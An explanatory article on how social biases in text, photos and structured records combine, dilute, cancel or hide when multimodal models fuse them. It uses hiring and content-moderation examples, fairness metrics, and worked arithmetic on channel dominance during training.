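# How biases from text, faces and structured records combine in multimodal models

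## What does it mean for a model to combine biased channels?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that produces a single output from more than one kind of input, such as text, photographs, speech, or structured records like the columns of a job application. Researchers call each kind of input a modality, or channel. Companies use these models to screen recorded job interviews and moderate short videos, and medical researchers build them to read scans alongside clinical notes. Any channel can carry a bias against a social group. When a model combines channels, the biases may add up, partly offset one another, or persist without being detected by the usual checks.

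Suppose a woman applies for a job with résumé fields (such as education, experience and languages), a biography of a few sentences, and a photograph of her face. A model has to turn these three inputs into one score between 0 and 1 for how strongly she merits an interview. *Exploring Fusion Techniques in Multimodal AI-Based Recruitment* (Swati, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) compares ways of combining these channels on FairCVdb, a collection of 24,000 synthetic profiles of this form.

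### From three inputs to one score

Fusion is the step at which a model combines its channels. In late fusion, the easiest kind to picture, three separate models each score the applicant, and a last step merges the scores. If her fields score 0.70, her biography 0.60 and her photo 0.50, a plain average gives 0.60. More generally, the score is s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃, where the weights w add up to one. Each model receives only one channel, so none of them can learn that a two-year break in employment means something different when the biography mentions military service.

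Early fusion joins the inputs before any part of the system has learned to predict the score. It combines the seven résumé fields with the numbers that represent the biography and the photo in one list, and a single model learns s = F(x₁, x₂, x₃) from that list. The model can learn the point about military service, but it can also learn to give a good recommendation less weight when the face belongs to a particular group.

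In intermediate fusion, each channel first passes through its own encoder, a network that condenses an input into a short list of numbers called an embedding. The system then joins the embeddings by placing them end to end, adding them, or passing them through another small network. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) calls this "joint fusion". *MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical version in which the error in the final prediction adjusts the fusion network and the encoders during the same training run. The photo encoder therefore learns to extract whatever makes the combined score more accurate, given what the other two channels already supply.

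Researchers use these labels differently. Zubair and colleagues reserve "early" for the joining of raw inputs, whereas Swati and colleagues apply it to the joining of extracted features, which other researchers would call intermediate. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, describe the fusion in the TikTok moderation system they audited as late, although it joins two encodings rather than two predictions. The same system also pastes transcribed speech and on-screen text into one string before any encoder processes them. Li and Tang (2024), in *Multimodal Alignment and Fusion*, a survey of more than 260 studies, consider the old boundaries blurred because current models mix channels at several depths. For questions about bias, whether any single learned component receives several channels at once matters more than the label. If none does, one channel cannot change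 how another affects the output.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Papers on two different problems use the word "bias", often under nearly identical titles. In the social sense, bias is unequal treatment of groups of people. In *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) take their definition from psychological testing, where bias is systematic error that affects the assessment of one group differently from that of another. A difference between groups is not enough to show bias, since a tape measure that shows men to be taller on average is accurate and needs no correction. Booth and colleagues also distinguish bias from fairness, which they treat as a value judgment about how people measure something and use the result.

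In the technical sense, bias means modality bias, a model's over-reliance on one channel. *Tri-PvP* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on conflicting images, sounds and text, defines it as a systematic tendency to rely on one input stream when the streams are unequal or disagree. *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* (2025) describes a typical symptom, in which a model keeps answering confidently when the image is noisy or absent. Modality bias need not involve any social group. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (2025) deals only with modality bias and sets aside work on social bias as similar in theme but different in subject.

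A model can have either fault without the other, but over-reliance can produce unequal treatment. Suppose that among equally qualified applicants, men and women have the same average score on the résumé fields, but men score 0.03 higher on the biography and 0.12 higher on the photo. Late fusion with equal weights gives a gap of 0.05. If the photo takes 80 percent of the weight and the other channels 10 percent each, the gap roughly doubles to 0.099, even though no channel has become more biased. If the fields take the 80 percent instead, the gap drops to 0.015. Over-reliance passes on whatever bias the favored channel has, which may be little or none.

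Zubair and colleagues argue that uneven learning across channels may intensify group bias, and that differences between groups may in turn make learning more uneven. Different groups may be easier to predict from different channels, which pushes training toward the channel that suits the group with more influence on the total error. Suppose photos predicted past interview decisions well for men, and most past applicants were men. Training would then give the photo more weight for everyone.

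### Protected attributes, proxies and group gaps

A protected attribute is a trait on which decisions should not, or may not lawfully, depend. For employment in the United States, Booth and colleagues list age, disability, race, religion or belief, sex, gender, LGBTQ status, and pregnancy or maternity. A proxy is an input that reveals such a trait without naming it. Our applicant may leave the gender box empty, but her first name, a line in her biography about captaining a women's hockey team, and above all her photograph reveal it. When Booth and colleagues withheld gender from their model of recorded interviews, they noted that acoustic features such as vocal pitch still revealed it. They also suspected that these features contained information relevant to the job ratings, so removing every proxy may reduce accuracy.

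A group gap is the difference between two groups in average score, error or selection rate. A gap in average score is evidence of bias only if there is some further reason to think that the groups do not differ in the quality being scored. In the invented figures above, that reason is the assumption that the groups are "equally qualified".

### The measures

For the selection measures in the table, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 40 in each group are qualified, and the system invites 30 men and 21 women. Each of the other rows has its own example.

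| Measure | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rates of two groups | 30% against 21%: a gap of 9 points |
| True-positive-rate gap | Selection rates among the qualified only | 28 of 40 men (70%) against 18 of 40 women (45%): a gap of 25 points |
| Adverse impact ratio | The lower selection rate divided by the higher | 21% ÷ 30% = 0.70 |
| Mean absolute error | Average distance between predicted and labelled scores | Predictions 0.50 and 0.70, labels 0.60 and 0.65: (0.10 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.075 |
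| Kullback-Leibler divergence | How far one group's spread of scores departs from another's | Half of men and a quarter of women score "high", the rest "low": 0.14 |
| AUROC for predicting gender | How often a classifier rates a random woman as more probably female than a random man | Right in 3 of 4 woman–man pairs: 0.75 |

Demographic parity and the true-positive-rate gap can give different results. If 40 men and 20 women were qualified and the system invited exactly those 60 people, the true-positive rates would both be 100 percent, but the selection rates would differ by 20 percentage points. For this reason, the testing standards that Booth and colleagues follow reject equal outcomes as a definition of fairness, though they treat unequal outcomes as grounds for closer scrutiny.

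The usual 0.8 threshold for the adverse impact ratio comes from the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), under which US agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. But on June 9 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. The opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims over unequal effects, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). By October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

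Whatever happens to the ratio legally, it is unstable in small samples. Booth and colleagues selected the top tenth of about 500 mock interviewees by predicted hireability. This group included 11 percent of the women and 8 percent of the men, and dividing the men's unrounded rate by the women's gives a ratio of 0.70. The percentages imply that about 36 women and 15 men were selected. Replacing two of those women with two men would raise the ratio above 0.8.

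Mean absolute error measures how close a model's predictions are to the labels, the scores it learned from. If past interviewers scored women unfairly low, a model that copies those scores exactly has an error of zero. Low error is therefore a good sign for fairness if the labels are unbiased, but a bad sign if they are biased.

Kullback-Leibler divergence is often used with too little care. For score bands with shares p in one group and q in the other, it is the sum of p × ln(p/q), and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping the groups changes the value slightly (0.13 instead of 0.14 in the example), and the value doesn't show which group scores higher. It also depends heavily on the spread of the scores. For two bell curves of equal width, the divergence is the squared difference of the averages divided by twice the variance. A gap of 0.05 between the averages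 gives 0.125 when the standard deviation is 0.10, and 2.0 when it is 0.025. So a channel that scores all applicants within a narrow band can show a large divergence even when the groups differ by only a few points. Booth and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own measure of standardized differences, because their model's predictions covered a narrower range than the human ratings.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking. An auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from a model's embeddings. A high AUROC means that the embeddings contain information about gender, whether or not the model's final score depends on it. Subasi and Chudziak ran a similar probe for language, scored with macro-F1 instead of AUROC. It reached 0.71 on the text branch, against a chance level of 0.30,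 and 0.34 on the video branch, against 0.33. Researchers also compare AUROC on the model's main task across groups, which measures unequal accuracy rather than how well an embedding reveals gender.

### Four sources of bias in combined systems

Swati and colleagues name four sources of bias in multimodal systems: integration complexity, unbalanced representation, alignment, and the compounding of the biases in each channel. They do not define these terms, so examples are needed to explain them.

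Integration complexity covers the engineering needed to make different kinds of input fit together. The TikTok system keeps only the first 64 word pieces (the fragments a language model splits text into) of each clip's combined speech and on-screen text. The limit is the same for every language, but Vietnamese breaks into more pieces per character than English. Subasi and Chudziak found that, as a result, the median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4 percent of its text, compared with 76.2 percent for the median English clip. An applicant could lose the last two sentences of her biography in the same way if its language splits into more pieces. Vietnamese clips were the majority in this dataset, which suggests that being in the majority does not protect a group from this kind of harm.

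"Unbalanced representation" can mean that some groups are missing from the data. Booth and colleagues describe a system that judges hireability from tone of voice and gesture but has learned only from White speakers, so it misses the patterns of everyone else. The term can also mean that the channels have unequal influence, as when the photo outweighs the biography. A larger and more diverse set of photographs would help with the missing groups but might not reduce the photo's excessive weight.

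Alignment is training that places matching inputs from different channels close together in one shared space. In the basic version that Li and Tang give, a matching photo and caption at distance d incur a penalty of d². A mismatched pair incurs (m − d)² if it is closer than a margin m, and no penalty otherwise. Training on millions of pairs pulls photos toward the words that tend to accompany them. If captions mention engineering more often beside pictures of men, a man's photo ends up nearer to "engineer" than a woman's. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on CLIP, a widely used image–text model, and two related models. Images of White people had stronger associations with collective in-group words than images of Asian, Black or Latino people. The photographs came from a database of 597 people recruited in the United States, and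 Adewumi and colleagues would have liked the experiment to include other databases.

Compounding differs from the rest of the list because it requires existing biases. The biography model deducts a few points from our applicant's score because of how women tend to describe themselves, the photo model deducts more because of her face, and her final score includes both deductions.

### Compounding, dilution, cancellation and masking

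When "compounding" describes a result, it has the stricter meaning that the combined group gap is larger than any single channel's gap. For the channels with gaps of 0.00, 0.03 and 0.12, a fused score with a gap of 0.15 on the same scale would be compounding. Their equal-weight average, with a gap of 0.05, is an example of dilution, in which the combined gap lies between the smallest and largest channel gaps. Cancellation requires biases in opposite directions. If a biography favored women by 0.10 and a photo favored men by 0.12, their average would favor men by only 0.01, less than either channel's gap.

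Masking occurs when an overall measure shows little or no gap although biased effects persist inside the system. Cancellation can cause this. In the case just described, the averages nearly agree, but a woman with a brief, neutral biography still gets the full deduction for her photo, with no credit from her biography to offset it.

Masking is hard to establish. In the TikTok audit, the system wrongly flagged 9.86 percent of harmless Vietnamese clips and 8.70 percent of harmless English ones, similar rates even though its text limit cut the two languages unequally. But the sample had only 142 harmless Vietnamese clips and 46 harmless English ones. Subasi and Chudziak calculated that the test would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the Vietnamese rate had reached about 27 to 30 percent. The classifier may make equal decisions despite the unequal input, or the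 sample may be too small to show that it doesn't. They did not retrain the system with a larger text limit, which could have distinguished between these explanations.

Dilution causes the most confusion in practice, because whether it makes a model fairer depends on the starting point. *FAIR_XAI* (2026) uses text as its baseline and reports that adding other signals "dilutes text-specific bias" in models that assess wellbeing. It suggests that text encoders pick up gendered language and dialect, which voice and face counterbalance. An employer who adds a photo to unbiased résumé fields also gets dilution, but the system becomes less fair. *The Multimodal Paradox* (2025) compares a medical model with versions of the same model that use fewer channels, and finds that in one dataset the racial gap in selection rates widened with each added channel.

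The claim that "fusion made it worse" is incomplete without a comparison, which may be with the least biased channel, the most biased channel or the training labels. In the hiring experiment by Swati and colleagues, when the labels contained a gender penalty, late fusion had a divergence of 0.481 between men's and women's scores. That was far above the 0.011 for the résumé fields and nearly twice the 0.262 for the labels, but far below the 1.842 for the photo. The relevant comparison depends on the practical question. An employer deciding whether to ask for a photo needs to compare fusion with the résumé fields, while one replacing a face-only screening tool needs to compare it with the photo. Comparing fusion with the labels shows whether the model has added to the bias it learned from them, though a model that only matches the labels has still inherited their bias.

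## When do biases add up, and when do they cancel?

Late fusion with fixed weights is simple enough to work out exactly. Take two channels with positive weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to one. Men's average combined score is w₁ times their average in one channel plus w₂ times their average in the other, and the same goes for women. Subtracting the women's average from the men's gives the group gap:

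g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂

The combined gap is the weighted average of the channel gaps. If a photo favors men by 0.12 and a biography favors them by 0.03, any positive weights give a combined gap between 0.03 and 0.12. Averaging with positive weights can therefore dilute or cancel biases, measured in score points, but cannot compound them. Negative weights remove this limit. If a fitted model gave the photo a weight of 2 and the biography a weight of −1, which also add up to one, the gap would be 0.21.

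An employer who interviews the top scorers, however, cares about rank, which depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of scores. A gap of 0.05 changes few decisions if scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, but many if most applicants fall between 0.55 and 0.65. Even when a model takes a plain average of two biased channels, the combined gap can be larger, relative to the spread, than the gap in either channel alone.

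### The gap relative to the spread

The standardized gap, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of scores within a group. To combine two channels, first express each channel's scores in units of its own standard deviation, so that both have a variance of one. Their plain average has a gap of (d₁ + d₂)/2. Its variance is (1 + 1 + 2r)/4, or (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the two channels' scores among people of the same group. Dividing the gap by the square root of the variance gives

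d = (d₁ + d₂) / √(2(1 + r))

The formula comes from research on hiring tests. *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009) uses it to predict the effect of adding one test to another.

Suppose women lose 0.05 in each of two channels, photo and biography, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.10. Each channel then has a standardized gap of 0.5. If the channels are uncorrelated, averaging them keeps the 0.05 deduction, because women lose that amount in both. But the standard deviation falls to 0.071, because a higher biography score often offsets a low photo score. The standardized gap therefore rises to 0.71.

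Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 equally qualified women apply, their scores follow bell curves, and the employer invites the top 10 percent. With one channel, the employer invites about 1,420 men and 580 women, an adverse impact ratio of 0.41. With both, it invites about 1,568 men and 432 women, and the ratio falls to 0.28. The table gives the results for other combinations, with a minus sign marking a channel that favors women.

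| Channel gaps | Correlation r | Combined gap | Adverse impact ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (one channel) | – | 0.50 | 0.41 | Starting point |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.28 | Compounding |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.35 | Compounding |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | No change |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.53 | Dilution |
| 0.5 and −0.3 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.78 | Cancellation |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Complete cancellation |

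These ratios depend on how selective the employer is. Sackett and colleagues calculate that a gap of 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.20 when the employer accepts 1 percent of the majority group, 0.62 at 50 percent and 0.98 at 99 percent. (Their figure at 10 percent is 0.38 instead of 0.41, because they fix the acceptance rate of the majority group and not of all applicants.)

How much the biases compound depends on the correlation r between the channels. At r = 1 the channels rank the applicants within each group identically, so the extra channel averages nothing out. At r = 0 the channels share only the bias, which is an extreme case for useful channels, because two channels that both measure ability well will usually give high scores to the same applicants. If half of the variance in each channel reflects ability and the rest is independent noise, r is 0.5 and the combined gap is 0.58. Adding more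 channels of the same kind pushes the gap toward 0.71, because the noise averages out until only differences in ability contribute to the spread.

This kind of compounding is therefore a side effect of better measurement. The averaged score ranks women against other women, and men against other men, more accurately than either channel does alone. The deduction that separates the two groups is the only error that averaging doesn't reduce, so it has more influence on who gets an interview.

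Adding a less biased channel can still widen the combined gap. If two channels are uncorrelated, the combined gap is larger than either channel's own gap whenever the smaller gap is more than 41 percent of the larger. For example, if one channel has a gap of 0.5, adding any channel with a gap above 0.21 pushes the combined gap above 0.5. If the channels are correlated at r = 0.5, the threshold rises to 73 percent, or 0.37 in this example. An employer could therefore add a photo model that is clearly less biased than its biography model and get a more lopsided shortlist than the biography model would produce alone.

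Adding an unbiased channel always reduces the combined gap in this model, but by less than people expect. Sackett and others found that many of their colleagues guessed by "splitting the difference", which would combine gaps of 1.0 and 0 into 0.5. The correct figure for uncorrelated tests is 0.71, and a third, fourth and fifth unbiased test reduce it to 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45. These figures come from the general formula for k equally weighted channels, which divides the sum of the gaps by √(k + k(k − 1)r), where r is now the average correlation between channels. An earlier study of hiring tests, *Adverse Impact and Predictive Efficiency of Various Predictor Combinations* (1997), similarly found that adding low-gap tests to a high-gap ability test made the group difference substantially smaller, but most combinations still failed the four-fifths rule.

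In a real applicant pool, chance can hide or mimic any of these effects. Sackett and colleagues give the probabilities for 300 applicants, 60 of them from a minority group, competing for 30 places. A test with no group gap produces a ratio below 0.8 in 24.2 percent of such pools, and a test with a gap of 0.5 produces a ratio of 0.8 or more in 11.5 percent. An employer therefore cannot learn much by comparing the ratio before and after adding a channel in a single pool of this size.

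### Averaging in real networks

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this averaging effect in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*. They trained networks on photographs of faces from different random starting points, then compared ensembles, which average the predictions of ten networks, with the average single network. The ensemble was 2.2 percentage points more accurate at judging whether a person was 40 or older. But the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions also grew by 2.2 points, and the gap in true-positive rates by 1.7 points. Most of the loss in fairness came from adding a second network to the first, which is also the step where averaging removes the most noise.

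The experiment matches the formula only partly. All ten networks received the same photo, so there was only one channel. Some gaps shrank, such as the difference in true-positive rates between younger and older people, which fell by 0.7 points when the task was to predict gender. Schweighofer and colleagues also explain the effect differently. The formula assumes that noise is equally large in both groups, whereas they found that the networks' predictions differed from one another more for some groups than for others, so averaging helped some groups more. Both mechanisms could operate in a multimodal system, and a wider gap after fusion doesn't show which one caused it.

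### Biases in opposite directions

When one channel favors men and the other favors women, their gaps have opposite signs in the formula and offset each other. Channels with gaps of 0.5 and −0.3 combine to a gap of 0.14 if they are uncorrelated. Even this small gap gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.78 when the employer selects the top 10 percent, just under the usual warning threshold of 0.8.

Biases with opposite signs do not always cancel. Gaps of 0.5 and −0.1, for example, combine to 0.28, which is dilution. For uncorrelated channels, the threshold is again 41 percent of the larger gap. If the smaller gap exceeds it, the biases compound when they point the same way and cancel when they point opposite ways. An auditor who knows only the sizes of the two gaps therefore cannot predict which will happen.

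Biases can cancel in the group averages without canceling for each person. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) describes a company whose interview score equals ability plus a bonus for belonging to the favored group. If another input equals the bonus exactly, the company can subtract it from the score and recover ability. Every applicant then gets the score they would have had as a member of the other group. Averaging a biography that favors women with a photo that favors men gives the two groups similar scores on average, but the errors may fall on different people.

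The difference shows when an input is missing. With the earlier opposing gaps of 0.10 and 0.12, a typical man might score 0.60 on his biography and 0.62 on his photo, and an equally qualified woman 0.70 and 0.50, for averages of 0.61 and 0.60. If neither supplies a photo and the system relies on the biography alone, he gets 0.60 and she gets 0.70, so the full bias of the biography model returns. If the system instead fills the empty slot with the same neutral value for everyone, half of that bias returns, because the biography still has half the weight. Applicants with and without photos are also no longer comparable. When the system relies on the biography alone, the woman gains 0.10 by leaving out her photo, and the man loses 0.01.

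An audit of the average gap across all applicants could miss this. Suppose one applicant in ten of each gender supplies no photo. Applicants with photos contribute 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 in favor of men, and those without contribute 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010 in favor of women. The net gap is 0.001 in favor of women, smaller than the 0.01 gap in favor of men if everyone had sent a photo, although a tenth of the applicants face a gap of 0.10.

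*The Multimodal Paradox* removed input channels from medical models after training. On two hospital datasets, the models became less accurate and less fair, even when only one or two minor channels were missing. Fairness declined as measured by both selection rates and true-positive rates. The experiment did not test whether the complete models had relied on biases that offset each other, and poorer predictions for some patients could also have caused the decline in fairness.

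A smaller gap after removing a channel does not show that the channel was the source of bias. When Subasi and Chudziak replaced the video frames in the TikTok moderation system with a blank, the gaps between languages fell to zero because the system flagged every clip. Its accuracy dropped from 94.94 to 74.68 percent.

### A simulation of amplification

*More is Less?* (Drissi, 2024) set out to measure how often biases compound, and the limit on weighted averages helps in judging its results. The study took 18 categories of people, such as "Muslim", "American" and "Mental Disability", from a collection of images and phrases for testing stereotypes. Each category had a bias score for text, one for images and one for the two combined. Drissi called the result amplification if the combined score was above both of the others, mitigation if it was below both, and neutral if it was in between.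 The abstract reports amplification in 22 percent of categories, mitigation in 11 percent and a neutral result in 67 percent.

These percentages come from simulated scores, so they are not evidence about real models. One passage describes computing the scores from embeddings, but Drissi explains in the introduction that the text and image scores came from controlled random sampling, and that the combined score was a weighted combination of the two with added noise. If the weights are positive and add up to one, the combined score without noise always lies between the text and image scores, which makes every category neutral, so only the noise can produce amplification or mitigation.

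The main pattern Drissi reports is that amplification occurs when the two biases are comparable. The noise accounts for this too, since this setup would produce the same pattern whatever the stereotypes involved. With equal weights, the combined score starts halfway between the text and image scores. If these are 0.60 and 0.58, noise of just over 0.01 is enough for amplification, but if they are 0.90 and 0.40, it takes more than 0.25.

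The reported figures also conflict. The results section lists 4 categories with amplification, 1 with mitigation and 13 neutral, or 22, 6 and 72 percent. The abstract connects neutral results with higher text bias, but in the results section image bias was higher in about 77 percent of neutral cases. The claim that mitigation occurs when text bias dominates rests on a single category, "Hindu". All the reported scores are positive, so no category had biases in opposite directions, and the simulation contained no cancellation in the sense used here. The three-way comparison is sound, and researchers could apply it to scores from an actual model.

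### Groups that only a pair of channels reveals

So far each channel has carried its own separate bias. When a single learned component receives several channels, it can also respond to combinations.

Suppose, for simplicity, that two models can infer an applicant's gender only from the first name and race only from the photo. The applicants are Black women, Black men, White women and White men, in equal numbers. The first model deducts 0.06 from the score for being a woman and 0.06 for being Black. The second deducts 0.12 from Black women and nothing from anyone else. Both models have a gender gap of 0.06 and a racial gap of 0.06. An audit that reports the two gaps separately will produce identical results for both models, although White women lose 0.06 under the first and nothing under the second.

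Some combinations of rules make even those gaps disappear. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a classifier that accepts only Black men and White women. It accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all White people, but no Black women and no White men. Checking every combination of traits would reveal this, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no trait. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding violations among the subgroups is computationally hard in the worst case, though standard learning methods worked well enough in their tests on a dataset with 18 protected attributes. Each combination also contains fewer people than the broader groups it draws from, which worsens the small-sample problem seen in the TikTok audit.

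Two channels can also jointly reveal a protected attribute that neither reveals alone. Suppose every biography mentions a husband or a wife, half of the applicants are women, and same-sex marriages are equally common among men and women. Neither the word "wife" nor the gender of the face in the photo gives any clue to whether the marriage is a same-sex one, but the two together determine it. This relation is an exclusive-or, meaning that the answer depends only on whether two yes-or-no facts match. Dutta and colleagues call information of this kind synergistic. In their version, each feature alone carries zero bits about the group, and the two together carry one bit, enough to identify the group with certainty.

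An early-fusion model could learn to deduct points from applicants with same-sex spouses. A probe of either channel alone would not detect the attribute, and a model restricted to either channel would show no gap in scores.

Late fusion can't directly penalize applicants for being in a same-sex marriage, but they may still lose out. Suppose the photo model adds 0.10 for a man's face and the biography model adds 0.10 for the word "wife". Men with wives gain 0.20, women with husbands gain nothing, and men with husbands and women with wives gain 0.10. The average bonus is 0.10 for both kinds of marriage, so the group gap is zero. But if the employer interviews only those who gained 0.20, half of the applicants in opposite-sex marriages get an interview and nobody in a same-sex marriage does. The standardized formula misses this because it assumes that scores are equally spread out in both groups,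 but here they vary only among applicants in opposite-sex marriages.

The exclusive-or can also combine a protected attribute with a qualification. Dutta and colleagues describe an advertisement for a software job that the system shows to men with strong coding skills and to women with weak ones. If half of each group has strong skills, equal shares of men and women see the advertisement, so demographic parity holds exactly even though no skilled woman sees it. Comparing only skilled people would expose the problem, since all of the men and none of the women see the advertisement, but that requires a trustworthy measure of skill.

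Finally, an unbiased channel can bring out the bias in another. In another example from Dutta and colleagues, a coding-test score equals ability plus a group bonus, and an aptitude score equals ability alone. A model that subtracts the aptitude score from the coding score is left with the bonus, so its decision depends only on group membership. When both ability and group are evenly split yes-or-no variables, the coding score alone carries half a bit of information about the group, and the difference between the scores carries a full bit. Removing the aptitude score would make the decisions less dependent on group membership, even though that score has no group gap. The limit on weighted averages doesn't protect against this because the model gives the aptitude score a negative weight.

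### Fair parts and unfair wholes

These examples are cases of a more general result. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved that a system built from fair components can be unfair. They mainly use a standard called individual fairness, under which two people's chances of a good outcome may differ by no more than their relevant qualifications do. For example, people who are equally qualified for a job must have the same chance of seeing an advertisement for it.

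Dwork and Ilvento's proof concerns two advertisers competing for one space on a web page. Suppose a household-goods company bids to reach a woman 60 percent of the time and a man 20 percent of the time, because she is more likely to buy. An employer bids for each of them 50 percent of the time, because they are equally qualified. Each advertiser treats the two fairly for its own purpose. If the household-goods company wins whenever both bid, the woman sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the man with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. This gap equals the employer's bidding rate times the difference between the household-goods company's two rates, so it is zero only if one of those is zero. Dwork and Ilvento extend the proof to every tie-breaking rule, including random ones.

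Fair decisions can also combine into an unfair result when they all serve one purpose. Dwork and Ilvento consider students who apply to several colleges and need only one acceptance. If two students' qualifications entitle them to chances of 10 and 20 percent at each college, then after two independent applications their chances of at least one acceptance are 19 and 36 percent. The gap has grown from 10 points to 17, which is more than their qualifications justify. It eventually shrinks as the students apply to more colleges and both chances approach 100 percent. If every student already has at least a 50 percent chance of acceptance somewhere, adding another fair college that gives each student at least a 50 percent chance cannot make the system unfair.

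Groups with equal average pass rates can also end up with unequal ones when a screen is repeated. Suppose every member of one group has a 75 percent chance of passing, while half of the other group has a 100 percent chance and half has a 50 percent chance. Both groups average 75 percent. After two independent attempts, 93.75 percent of the uniform group has passed at least once, compared with 87.5 percent of the mixed group. The group rates now differ, even though individuals' chances have moved closer together. Dwork and Ilvento take this as a sign that group measures can mislead when a system has several parts.

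The same thing can happen in a hiring system that screens photos and biographies separately. Suppose each screen passes half of the men and half of the women. The same men pass both screens, but among women the photo model is so inaccurate that its results are unrelated to the biography model's. If the employer requires a pass on both, 50 percent of men and 25 percent of women get through. If a pass on either is enough, 50 percent of men and 75 percent of women do. Testing each screen separately would show parity in both cases, and the direction of the final gap would depend on the employer's rule for combining the results.

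Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system cannot show that the system is fair. Nor can it show that the system is unfair, because biased parts can form a fair whole. For competing advertisers, they propose a simple fix: choose one at random and let only that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement. This preserves fairness for each task but leaves the space empty more often.

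Adjusting the final numbers is riskier. In another of their examples, the employer notices that too few women see its job advertisement and raises its bids for women in general. It now outbids weak competitors and reaches more women without young children, but the household-goods company still outbids it for new mothers, whom that company values most. Men and women now see the advertisement at equal rates, but new mothers still don't see it. The employer may be unable to detect this, because its data are unlikely to include parental status and the law may forbid collecting it.

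## What decides which channel dominates?

The arithmetic so far took the weights as given. In a trained model, training sets them by reducing errors on past labels, without comparing the merits of the channels. This can lead to channel dominance, where the model relies too heavily on one input even though the neglected inputs would have improved its predictions.

### How one channel crowds out another

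Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. Each step compares the network's prediction with the label and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. In joint training, all the channels share one prediction and therefore one error. The gradient that reaches each encoder is proportional to the remaining error.

Suppose a model predicts whether past interviewers invited an applicant. It adds a number from the photo to a number from the biography and turns the sum z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This applicant got an invitation, so her label is 1. At first both channels contribute 0, so the probability and the error are both 0.5. Then the photo encoder learns a useful pattern and contributes 3, which raises the probability to 0.95 and reduces the error to 0.05.

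For this applicant, the biography encoder receives a gradient about a tenth as large as before. Her biography may contain better evidence than her photo, but little error is left for it to correct. The encoder still gets large gradients from applicants whom the photo model misjudges, but these applicants are a minority, and they include the cases in which the interviewers decided erratically.

### The race between two channels

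In a linear network, where each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, the competition between channels has an exact solution. A simple case is late fusion with two layers per channel, very small starting weights, and both inputs and the label scaled to a variance of one. Let c₁ be the covariance between the photo and the label, which measures how strongly they vary together, c₂ the covariance between the biography and the label, and r the correlation between the photo and the biography.

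At first, each channel's weights grow exponentially, at a rate set by its covariance with the label. If c₁ is larger, the network learns the photo first, at time t₁. By then the photo has accounted for part of what the biography could have explained, so the biography's growth rate drops from c₂ to c₂ − rc₁. The network learns the biography at time t₂, where

t₂/t₁ = 1 + (c₁ − c₂)/(c₂ − rc₁)

The table uses c₁ = 0.6 and c₂ = 0.5, so the photo is only slightly more predictive. The photo alone explains 36 percent of the variation in the labels.

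| Correlation r between channels | Time to learn the biography, relative to the photo | Variation explained by both channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 times as long | 61% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 41% |
| 0.7 | 2.25 times | 37% |
| 0.8 | 6 times | 36% |

The delay is longest when the channels overlap so much that the second adds almost nothing to accuracy. An engineer watching only accuracy would then have no reason to keep training, even though using both channels can change the group gap considerably. At r = 0.8, a score that weighted the channels equally would explain 34 percent of the variation, nearly as much as the photo alone. If only the photo were biased, that score would have roughly half the photo's gap. Training favors the photo because it predicts slightly better, regardless of how biased each channel is.

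The network may learn the less informative channel first, because learning speed depends on a channel's covariance with the label, and covariance depends on scale as well as relevance. With a label whose standard deviation is 1, photo features with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.4 with the label have a covariance of 0.8. Biography features with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 have a covariance of 0.6. The network therefore learns the photo first, although the biography explains 36 percent of the variation in the label and the photo only 16 percent. Rescaling the inputs removes this simple version of the problem, but not differences in scale that develop inside the encoders.

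The depth at which the channels join also affects how long after the photo the network learns the biography. Both channels use the layers after the join, so the growth of those layers' weights while the network learns the photo also speeds up learning of the biography. Each layer before the join serves only one channel, and its weights have to grow from near zero on that channel's signal alone. A three-layer linear network with starting weights of 0.01, the covariances in the table and r = 0.5 takes about 170 units of training time to learn the photo. It learns the biography more than 80 units later if the channels join only at the output, but less than 10 units later if they join one layer earlier. If both channels enter at the first layer, the network learns them at almost the same time.

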